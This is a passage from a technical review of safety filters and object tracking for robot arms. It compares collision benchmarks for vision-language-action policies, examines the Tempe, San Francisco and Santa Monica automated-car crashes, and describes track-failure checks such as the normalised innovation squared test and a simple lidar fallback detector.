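|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% |
| Orbit | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% |
| Average | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% |

The shield reduced the average collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success hardly changed. AEGIS did almost as well with a stationary hazard but fell up to 17 percentage points behind when the hazard moved. The shield tracks the hazard and also protects more of the arm than AEGIS does, and both differences contribute to this gap.

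#### Where the shield loses protection

To separate the sources of error, Agarwal replaced parts of the hazard estimate with exact values from the simulator. These results are for the 300 mm escape condition:

| Estimate of the hazard | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Fitted from images once and never updated | 30.29% |
| Fitted from images and moved by optical flow | 22.44% |
| Fitted from images and moved by the true displacement | 20.19% |
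| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% |

Exact information lowers the collision rate by 28 percentage points. A fixed estimate achieves 57% of this reduction, and optical flow raises this to 85%. Replacing optical flow with a perfect tracker would lower the collision rate by only two more percentage points.

The first step makes the comparison look slightly more precise than it is, because the detector received a different description of the hazard in the version without updates. In a separate test that used the same description throughout, updating the position at least once a second reduced collisions by 5 to 8 percentage points.

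Periodic detection did not help because the matching rule rejects any detection more than 50 mm from the last accepted one. The hazard moves 50 mm in one second. If the system accepts no detection during that second, it will reject every later correct one because the hazard is too far from the recorded position.

#### How often the tracker has to run

Agarwal also varied the number of control steps between optical flow updates. The last column of the table shows how long a hand would take to move as far as the hazard does between updates, assuming the 2 m/s hand speed that ISO 13855 uses for short distances.

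| Steps between updates | Movement of the hazard | Collisions | Time for a hand at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 2.5 to 50 mm | 22.76% to 24.84% | 1.25 to 25 ms |
| 40 | 100 mm | 28.37% | 50 ms |
| 80 | 200 mm | 29.97% | 100 ms |
| No updates | up to 300 mm | 30.29% | up to 150 ms |

The number of collisions hardly changes until the updates are more than 20 steps (one second) apart. This hazard moves slowly, however, so the result doesn't show that one update per second is enough for faster hazards. Even with an update at every 50 ms control step, a hand at 2 m/s would move 100 mm between updates, as far as this hazard moves in 40 steps. With updates 40 steps apart, most of the benefit of tracking disappeared. The comparison is only approximate, since a tracker that estimates velocity could predict part of the hand's movement.

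Faster updates also can't correct an inaccurate first fit. With optical flow, the estimated position was off by 48 to 50 mm at every update rate. With the true motion in place of optical flow, it was still off by 37 mm, so most of the error did not come from the tracker.

A second experiment measured how much such errors reduce the shield's benefit. On the static benchmark, the shield kept 92% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was shifted 25 mm away from the hazard, and 73% when it was shifted 50 mm. When Agarwal moved the hazard and left the ellipsoid behind, the shield kept only 82% of its benefit at 25 mm and 28% at 50 mm.

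#### Sixteen episodes on a real arm

Agarwal also tested the shield on an SO-101 arm, with a bottle or a box in its path. In the tests with a moving hazard, a person carried the object across by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 episodes with the shield and in 13 without it.

If the shield had no effect, a difference in contacts this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But three contacts in 16 episodes are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 46%, and a person can't repeat a movement exactly. The test shows that the system can work outside simulation, but it gives only a rough estimate of its failure rate.

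### Fixed and updated estimates

Both studies found that tracking helps when the obstacle moves and can make results slightly worse when the obstacle is still. The table shows the collision rates of comparable filters with and without updates.

| Test | Fixed estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, stationary obstacles | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 70.8% | 26.9% |
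| Agarwal, stationary hazards | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| Agarwal, hazard that moves 300 mm | 30.3% | 22.4% |

Tracking made a much larger difference in Park and colleagues' test than in Agarwal's, probably because Park's obstacles moved to get in the arm's way. In Agarwal's test, the arm collided less often the further the hazard slid, even without a filter, so the hazard must often have moved out of the way. An outdated estimate of an obstacle's position does less harm when the obstacle is moving out of the way.

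Tracking makes results worse for stationary objects because a position estimate that is already correct can't improve, and every update adds some noise. A tracker could avoid much of this problem by leaving the estimate unchanged until the measured movement clearly exceeds the noise, but it would then react slightly later when an object starts to move.

### Collisions that better tracking would not prevent

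The arm collided in 18% of Agarwal's episodes even when the hazard's exact shape and motion were known. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that collisions persisted in three other simulated tasks. They tested two versions of the AEGIS filter, one for the gripper alone and one that also covers other parts of the arm, and gave both the exact positions of moving obstacles. Collision rates fell from 62–93% without a filter to 16–29% with one.

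Some of these low rates are misleading. Zou and colleagues report that small corrections often disturbed the arm's grasp, so the task failed before the arm reached the moving obstacle. They also trained a separate policy that can wait for an obstacle to pass or take a longer way around. Given the same exact position data, it completed 42% to 60% of the tasks without a collision, compared with 9% to 41% for the two filters. It still collided in 8% to 31% of episodes. Even with perfect tracking, the result therefore depends heavily on how the robot responds.

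Agarwal's filter has several weaknesses that tracking can't fix. It has no velocity term, as discussed earlier. It predicts how the forearm will move when the gripper moves, but the real joint motion can differ. It also doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm.

The quadratic program can also have no solution. If the glass is between the gripper and the forearm, for example, moving one away may bring the other closer. Agarwal's software then sends the VLA model's original command to the arm, so the arm is unprotected when it has the least room. KNOWS stops the arm instead, but stopping is not always safe, as a later section explains.

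#### What the benchmarks count as a collision

SafeLIBERO records a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, even if the arm never touched it but, for example, pushed another object against it. In Agarwal's moving tests, the arm touched the hazard in 82% of the collisions without the shield and 48% of those with it. If only episodes with contact are counted, the shield reduced the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2%, a larger relative reduction than under the 1 mm rule.

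The rule also counts a nudge and a violent blow as the same event. The median displacement was 148 mm in the static tests without a filter, and 33 mm in the collisions that remained when the filter guarded all five parts of the arm. Either displacement may be serious for a full glass of water, but moving a heavy box 33 mm would hardly matter.

Wilkinson and colleagues found a related problem in the simulator, which calculates contacts using simplified shapes. These can extend beyond the visible objects, so the simulator sometimes records a contact while there is still a gap between the objects. The researchers confirmed 89% of the collisions recorded without a filter as real, but only 41% of those recorded with their own filter.

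#### From simulation to real objects

Most of this evidence comes from simulations of rigid objects. Agarwal's tracker and KNOWS both keep an object's original shape, so they don't suit cloth, cables or a human hand that opens and closes. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another simulated benchmark for VLA models, acknowledges that it can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

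Some studies leave out perception. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes obstacle positions directly from the simulator to test the control method on its own. Such results show what a filter can achieve with perfect tracking.

Experiments on real arms often make tracking easier than it would be in a home. Zou and colleagues attached printed markers to the obstacles so that an extra camera could measure their positions. Their policy reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40%, with 15 trials per task and scenario. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes an arm that avoided a sphere in a person's hand, using a motion capture system that supplied the sphere's position at every control step. The filter predicts how close the arm will come to the sphere during its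 planned motion, so it starts to correct early. In a home, neither markers nor motion capture would be available for a glass that someone has just put down.

### Filters that do not track objects

A filter can work from a map of occupied space, from sensors on the arm or directly from camera images, without distinguishing one object from another. Such filters are immune to identity switches but have other weaknesses.

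#### Rebuilding the occupied space

Wilkinson and colleagues' system, VLPSA, divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to determine which are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation for the free space. The same equation describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are kept cold. The solution is zero at every obstacle surface and rises smoothly towards open space, so the filter can use it as h.

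The filter applies its limit to hundreds of points across the whole arm and any object in the gripper. The limit also accounts for how fast h changes as the surroundings move, so an approaching hand tightens it even though the system does not track the hand or estimate its velocity.

On the static scenes of SafeLIBERO, VLPSA produced far fewer collisions than AEGIS but completed fewer tasks:

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
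|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Much of the benefit came from protecting the object in the gripper, which AEGIS doesn't do. The drop in task completion was largest in the Object suite, where VLPSA completed 39% of tasks, compared with 68% for AEGIS. One cause was that the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the VLA model then tried to pick up an object that the filter kept the arm from touching.

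Rebuilding the map once with 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 m wide took 262 ms on a high-end graphics card. VLPSA therefore uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which reduced the time to 8.5 ms. On the real arm, the map updates at more than 60 Hz, the solver runs at 40 Hz and the filter at 150 Hz. The system needs two lidars and two stereo cameras, while Agarwal's uses a single depth camera for tracking.

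Working without tracks doesn't remove the delay. The lidars complete at most 20 sweeps a second. If an obstacle that only the lidars can detect moves just after a sweep, the waits for the next sweep, map, solution and filter step can total about 100 ms. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm in that time. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the map lags further behind faster obstacles, and that a very fast obstacle may require the arm to move faster than it can.

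Occlusion also remains a problem. A cell stays occupied until a sensor detects something behind it. If a glass moves while it is hidden, the map keeps the old position occupied and shows nothing at the new one. The system ignores readings very close to the arm so that the arm doesn't try to avoid itself, which means it can miss an obstacle that starts in this zone. It still needs a detector to clear the target and destination from the map so that the arm can touch them.

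In one continuous trial on a real arm, VLPSA completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The calculated h stayed positive throughout. The trial shows that the parts can run together on real hardware, but a single trial can't establish a collision rate.

#### Sensing from the arm itself

*Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses proximity sensors on the arm to avoid two problems with cameras. The sensors detect how a nearby object changes the electric field around them. The arm's controller uses the measured distances to move away from obstacles while following a learned policy.

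One experiment compared the sensors with a depth camera, using the same controller for both. When the camera had a clear view, the arm avoided the obstacle with either system. When the arm blocked the camera's view of an approaching object, the camera version collided and the sensor version did not. The result was the same with a sheet of transparent glass, which did not appear in the depth image.

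The sensors detect only what is already near the arm, so they leave less time to react than a camera with a clear view. Their distance error was about 20 mm in either direction with a metal test object, and the signal also depends on an object's size, shape and material. Son and colleagues show individual runs but don't report how often each version collided. Their headline success rate of 91.3% is the share of trials in which the arm could complete its task after avoiding an obstacle. Without extra guidance for the policy, the rate was 25.0%.

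Proximity sensors could complement a tracker well. The tracker would cover the wider workspace, and the sensors would cover the moments when the arm blocks the camera's view of the glass.

#### A filter that works from camera images

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* replaces explicit geometry with a neural network. The network takes three recent colour images, the robot's speed and the planned command, and returns a safe command without producing a map, depth estimate or track. The filter runs on a wheeled robot, so the results don't directly carry over to arms.

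The network learns from a conventional control barrier function in a realistic simulation of the robot's surroundings. This teacher is given the exact positions of obstacles but accounts for a person only if at least one of the three images shows them. Otherwise the network would have to learn reactions to people it can't see. The teacher also adds a margin for uncertainty in the person's velocity. The trained network hit the person in 10.8% of simulated trials with this margin and 15.3% without it.

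Across three navigation policies and three locations, the filter raised the share of simulated trials without a collision from 53.0% to 86.1%. The teacher reached 91.5%, so the network lost little by working from images alone. In 180 real episodes, half with the filter, the collision-free share was 79% with it and 43% without it. The robot hit a person in 10 of 90 episodes with the filter and 29 of 90 without it.

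The filter needs only one ordinary camera and takes 9.2 ms on a small onboard computer. It can also learn to react to motion without a separate velocity estimate. However, it doesn't output the intermediate values that would help engineers find errors, such as a tracker's indication that its estimate is 300 ms old or that it has lost the glass. The network returns only a command, so engineers can't tell from its output whether it let a command through because the path was clear or because it failed to recognise a person.

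The network also enforces no explicit constraint when it runs, so the mathematical guarantees of a control barrier function don't apply to it. Each network is trained for one location, so to use the robot in a new building, its operator would have to film the space, build another simulation and train the filter again.

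## Road crashes in which tracking failed or came too late

Researchers testing robot arms count collisions over hundreds of episodes but rarely explain how any one of them happened. Crash investigators reconstruct individual collisions from the vehicle's recorded sensor data, sometimes to a hundredth of a second.

Three crashes of automated cars involved different tracking problems. In Tempe, Arizona, the software kept discarding the movement history of a pedestrian who was in view. In San Francisco, a car lost track of a person just before hitting her, then moved forward with her underneath. In Santa Monica, California, a child ran out from between stopped vehicles when the car was already close.

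### Tempe, 2018: a history lost at every change of class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

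| Time before impact | Car's speed | Class assigned to the woman | Path the system predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | other | static |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | alternately vehicle and other | alternately static and along that lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | bicycle | static |
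| 2.5 s | 45 mph | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system left the earlier positions out of the new prediction. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

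Each time the system changed the walking woman's classification, it started a new position history. A single position gives no velocity, so she appeared to be standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the system still predicted her path wrongly, because it expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to travel along the lane, and she was walking across it. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk.

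The lost history could have shown that she was moving. The system first detected her 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 6 m in that time, far more than a lidar's measurement error. But 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated her as a static object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, that plan had become impossible.

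#### One second without braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

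After the pause, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. But the recorded speeds suggest that the earlier prediction errors mattered more than the one-second pause in braking. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started braking then, within its limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, because its deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s². At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m.

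Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The new version can also predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk, no longer suppresses braking, and brakes hard even when it can only make a crash less severe. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and avoided her. The simulation combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

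The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's design switched off during automated driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

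#### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while she was distracted by her personal phone. It did not name a tracking error as the probable cause. Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

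The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company assessed risks poorly, rarely checked on its operators, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Its operators trained for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so the company knew of a hazard that its software did not account for. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department provided insufficient oversight.

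### San Francisco, 2023: a person the car no longer tracked

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its lane. Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise. The company described the defect in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) and commissioned two outside reports, one by lawyers and one on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from those two reports and drew safety lessons that were outside the reports' scope.

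After stopping at a red light, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver drove towards a crosswalk that the woman had begun to cross. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her there, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the Cruise car's software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. It dropped her track 2.0 seconds before the Cruise car hit her and recovered it only intermittently after that.

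The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 m ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. According to the technical report, braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. Arithmetic supports this, since the car needs 4.2 m to stop at 8 m/s², which leaves almost 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond. But the car sent its braking and steering commands only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

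The car finally braked when its software detected occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible person, without relying on a pedestrian track. This fallback does not need an object's identity or class, like the occupancy maps that some robot arms use. The braking came too late to prevent the impact but stopped the car less than two seconds afterwards.

In the recall report, Cruise wrote that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". Koopman points out that the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph at impact and did not brake harder than 0.5 g until afterward. Both descriptions may be correct, but Cruise's leaves out when the hard braking started.

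#### Moving off with someone under the car

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying still and pulling over, based partly on where on the car the impact occurred. To locate the impact, it relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidars. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

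The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped again because a wheel was slipping; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car only after it had begun to pull over.

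As with the hidden glass earlier, losing track of a person at close range is weak evidence that the path is clear, because the person may be where the sensors can't detect them well. This car's lidars had a poor view of the space next to and under it. The woman's last known position was directly in front of the car, an impact had followed, and no sensor had detected her leaving, so under the car was one of the most likely places for her to be.

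Blocking a lane by staying still unnecessarily is also far less harmful than moving with someone underneath, which can cause severe injuries. Once the car had stopped, it had no urgent need to move, so a faster tracker was unnecessary. Koopman argues that remote staff should at least have had to approve any further movement. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

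Koopman and Cruise's lawyers disagree more about the first impact. The lawyers' report emphasises that this impact would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman, and some Cruise employees considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through that collision. Koopman replies that other people's driving errors are predictable in general, and that a person stuck in traffic beside the car was already a reason for caution. The technical report partly supports him, since it lists the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor.

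### Santa Monica, 2026: a child who came into view too late

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries. On 3 March the NTSB released preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice opening the US vehicle safety regulator's own investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video from the school and the car, places it in the queue.

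The evidence that the car tracked the girl quickly comes from Waymo. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also states, based on the company's model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the initial speed and the braking but give no speed at impact.

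#### Slower driving or faster tracking

Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison of driving more slowly and braking sooner. Suppose the car was travelling at 17 mph when the girl came into view, began braking at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds, and hit her at 6 mph. It would then have been about 4.7 m away when she appeared. It would have just stopped in time if it had been travelling at 16 mph, or if it had begun braking about 60 ms earlier at 17 mph.

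Either remedy might therefore have prevented this contact, but slower driving can also prevent contact when a child appears much closer. A car at 17 mph needs 3.6 m to stop even with no delay, while a car at 10 mph needs only 2.1 m, including the 0.2-second delay. A slower car also gives a child more time to get out of the way, and this girl had already crossed most of the car's width.

Whether the car should have been driving more slowly is disputed. Koopman told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted earlier to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. The NHTSA notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution. Detecting these warning signs did not require tracking the girl. The section on occlusion described how a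 planner can use them to set a speed limit.

However, the car was already driving 8 mph below the 25 mph limit where it hit her. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that early information indicated she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). A writer for The Autopian thought a human driver would probably have hit her too (*A self driving Waymo hit a kid*). Driving at 10 mph past every queue of stopped cars would also make many journeys longer.

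The crash happened about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next argued in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had therefore probably been speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but the NTSB has not reported it. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 7 m at a fairly gentle acceleration of 0.9 m/s².

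Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns the response once the danger has appeared, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, explains that Waymo's earlier human model came from near-crashes in which the driver was already looking at the hazard. Real drivers can't always be that attentive, so the model is a demanding standard for reactions. But it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached the queue at 17 mph.

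In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a careful, competent driver, based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the model can also reproduce how people drive leading up to a crash, which is the part in dispute here. Both federal investigations were still open then, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

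### How the three failures differ

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 5.6 s before impact | at least 38 s before impact | as the girl emerged, according to Waymo |
| Problem | position known, movement history discarded | track lost before impact, person under the car not tracked | no view of the girl until the car was close |
| Most direct remedy | keep the history when the class changes | assume that the lost person is still there | approach more slowly |

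For a safety filter, the Tempe error corresponds to an obstacle with a recent position but a false velocity of zero. If the sensors had had a higher frame rate, the software would have discarded the additional positions too. A tracker could keep one motion history per object and store the class as a separate, uncertain label, so that it doesn't lose the history when it is unsure what the object is.

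In the San Francisco crash, the equivalent of the filter would be a constraint that is dropped when the track is lost. The remedy there also depends on how the car responds, as the two driverless cars' behaviour after impact shows. The Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the NTSB found that it moved to the kerb only after a remote worker had called 911 and sent it directions. The girl had already walked to the kerb by herself.

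### How often such failures occur

We can't calculate a failure rate from these three crashes, because they became public only after someone was hurt and investigators examined the data. If a car discards a pedestrian's tracking history but the pedestrian stops at the kerb, there is usually no crash report.

Distance driven without a crash doesn't provide the rate either. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode at all locations, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those numbers don't show how many times the software had reset a pedestrian's track without consequences.

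Cruise estimated that, because of its defect, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 950 systems in the recall each drove 50,000 miles a year, that rate would mean one such collision every two and a half months to two years. The estimate covers only the wrong response after a collision, not lost tracks in general, and it comes from the company's own driving data and simulations.

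The systems also differ too much for their crashes to be combined into one failure rate. Uber was testing an experimental system with a human operator, while Cruise and Waymo ran driverless cars. Uber and Cruise also changed their software after the crashes. To estimate how often tracking fails, a developer would need to log every lost or reset track, including the harmless ones, along with the distance driven and the number of people the car passed.

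## Detecting a failing track and falling back

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco kept driving after their software had discarded a pedestrian's history or lost track of her. A robot can avoid some such collisions if it notices in time that a track has become unreliable and switches to a safer behaviour. It can check the track itself or compare the tracker's output with a second detector's.

### Checks on the system's own tracks

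| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the age of the estimate | late or missing data | a recent estimate that is wrong |
| Limit on jumps in position | a sudden switch to a distant object | slow drift |
| Agreement in appearance | drift onto the background | a switch to an object that looks the same |
| Agreement in depth | an object that is hidden or gone | errors with transparent objects |
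| Innovation test | measurements that contradict the prediction | any error while no measurement arrives |

The age limit works only if the timestamps are correct. If a faulty camera driver keeps sending the same image with a new timestamp, every estimate looks fresh.

A limit on jumps has to grow with the time since the last accepted measurement:

allowed jump = v_max × t + e

Here v_max is the object's assumed top speed, t is the time since that measurement and e allows for measurement error. For a top speed of 20 cm/s and an error of 3 cm, the limit is 4 cm after one 50 ms control step and 23 cm after one second. Agarwal's refitting rule failed largely because its limit was fixed. If a tracker rejects several consecutive measurements that agree with one another, the track is more likely to be wrong than the measurements.

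Depth can show why an object has disappeared. Suppose a glass should be 90 cm from the camera. If the depth image shows 60 cm at that point, something is in front of the glass, perhaps the arm. If it shows 110 cm, the camera can see past where the glass should be, so the track has drifted or the glass has gone. However, a clear glass can also produce the 110 cm reading without having moved.

#### The innovation test

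The innovation is the difference between a measurement and the Kalman filter's prediction of it. A difference of 5 cm is alarming if the filter expects errors of 1 cm and unremarkable if it expects 5 cm. The test therefore scales the innovation by its predicted spread, using a formula given in *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021):

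NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

NIS stands for normalised innovation squared. ν is the innovation and S is its predicted covariance, which combines the prediction's uncertainty with the detector's. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) notes that NIS follows a chi-square distribution if the model is linear and the errors are normally distributed. For a two-dimensional position, 95% of NIS values then lie below 5.99.

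Suppose the predicted standard deviation is 2.5 cm in each direction and a detection is off by 4.5 cm in both. Its NIS is (4.5/2.5)² + (4.5/2.5)² = 6.48, so it fails the test. A detection off by 4.5 cm in only one direction scores 3.24 and passes.

A good track fails a 95% normalized innovation squared (NIS) test on 5% of measurements, which at 20 Hz means one false alarm per second. Waiting for three failures in a row reduces false alarms to about one every seven minutes if the errors are independent, but it delays a real alarm by an extra 100 ms. The system can also average the NIS over several measurements. For 20 two-dimensional measurements, the average should be about 2, and it stays below 2.79 in 95% of cases. A high average means that the filter underestimates its errors or has a constant bias, while a low one means that it overestimates them.

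A normal average NIS (normalized innovation squared) doesn't prove that a filter's settings are right. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a simulated filter in which one noise setting was almost three times its true value and others were also off. The filter's average NIS matched that of a correctly tuned filter, and only the spread of its NIS values differed.

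Many trackers also discard measurements that fail the test, so the remaining ones match the filter's predictions more closely than the full set would. According to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025), the usual interpretation of the statistic is then invalid unless modified. With a cut-off of 5.99 in two dimensions, the statistic averages about 1.7 over accepted measurements even if the filter is correct. An engineer who still expects an average of 2 can mistake a slightly overconfident filter for a correct one.

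#### No measurement, no alarm

While a glass is hidden, the filter has no innovation to test, so the alarm can't fire, however far the coasting track drifts from the glass. Software that treats the absence of an alarm as a sign that the track is good will therefore rely on it unchecked.

The test is also weak when the glass reappears. In the earlier coasting example, the standard deviation of the position grew to 20 cm after two seconds. In one dimension, the test then accepts any detection within 39 cm of the prediction, so it could easily accept a different glass.

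The age limit still works during an occlusion, and the depth image can confirm that something is blocking the view. A tracker should therefore report to the safety filter whether each estimate has recently passed a test, failed one or not been tested.

### A second detector that engineers can analyse

Checking existing tracks can't reveal an obstacle that was never tracked. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) address this in *Perception Simplex* by running a second, much simpler detector alongside the learned one in a self-driving car.

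The simple detector uses only the geometry of lidar points. In each direction, it works upwards from the lowest beam and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. A road is nearly flat, so a change in slope of more than 10° marks the start of an obstacle. The detector measures how far away the obstacle is and how much of the road it blocks, but doesn't classify it, so the changes of class that erased the pedestrian's history in Tempe would not affect it.

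The system brakes if the simple detector finds an obstacle that the learned detector's objects don't cover and the car could collide with it before stopping. If the learned detector then finds it too, the system releases the brakes, even if a collision follows. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer. Hitting it may be better than causing a crash with other vehicles, and the simple layer can't determine which is better. The system therefore doesn't prevent planned collisions with detected objects, such as those that Xiong and colleagues analysed.

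#### The safe speed and its assumptions

The guarantee holds up to a maximum speed:

v_max = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

This is the speed limit given earlier for a stationary obstacle. Here a is the car's deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the distance at which the simple detector is certain to find an obstacle of a given height, minus a safety margin. For an obstacle 0.75 m high (the back of a saloon car), a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 ms, Bansal and colleagues calculate a safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The car needs only 21 m to stop from that speed. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but its 32 beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle far away can fall between them.

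The 10 ms delay is optimistic. In the same paper's measurements, the simple detector took up to 38 ms and the decision software up to 10 ms more. With that combined 48 ms delay, the safe speed falls slightly, to 17.4 m/s. If the car also has to wait 100 ms for a complete lidar sweep, the safe speed falls to 16.7 m/s.

The guarantee also depends on these conditions:

- The obstacle is stationary or moving away, and it is at least as tall as the assumed minimum.
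- Each lidar beam returns from the first solid surface it meets. Fog, dust and transparent surfaces can prevent this. Haze can cut the range by a factor of ten, which would reduce the safe speed to about 12 m/s.
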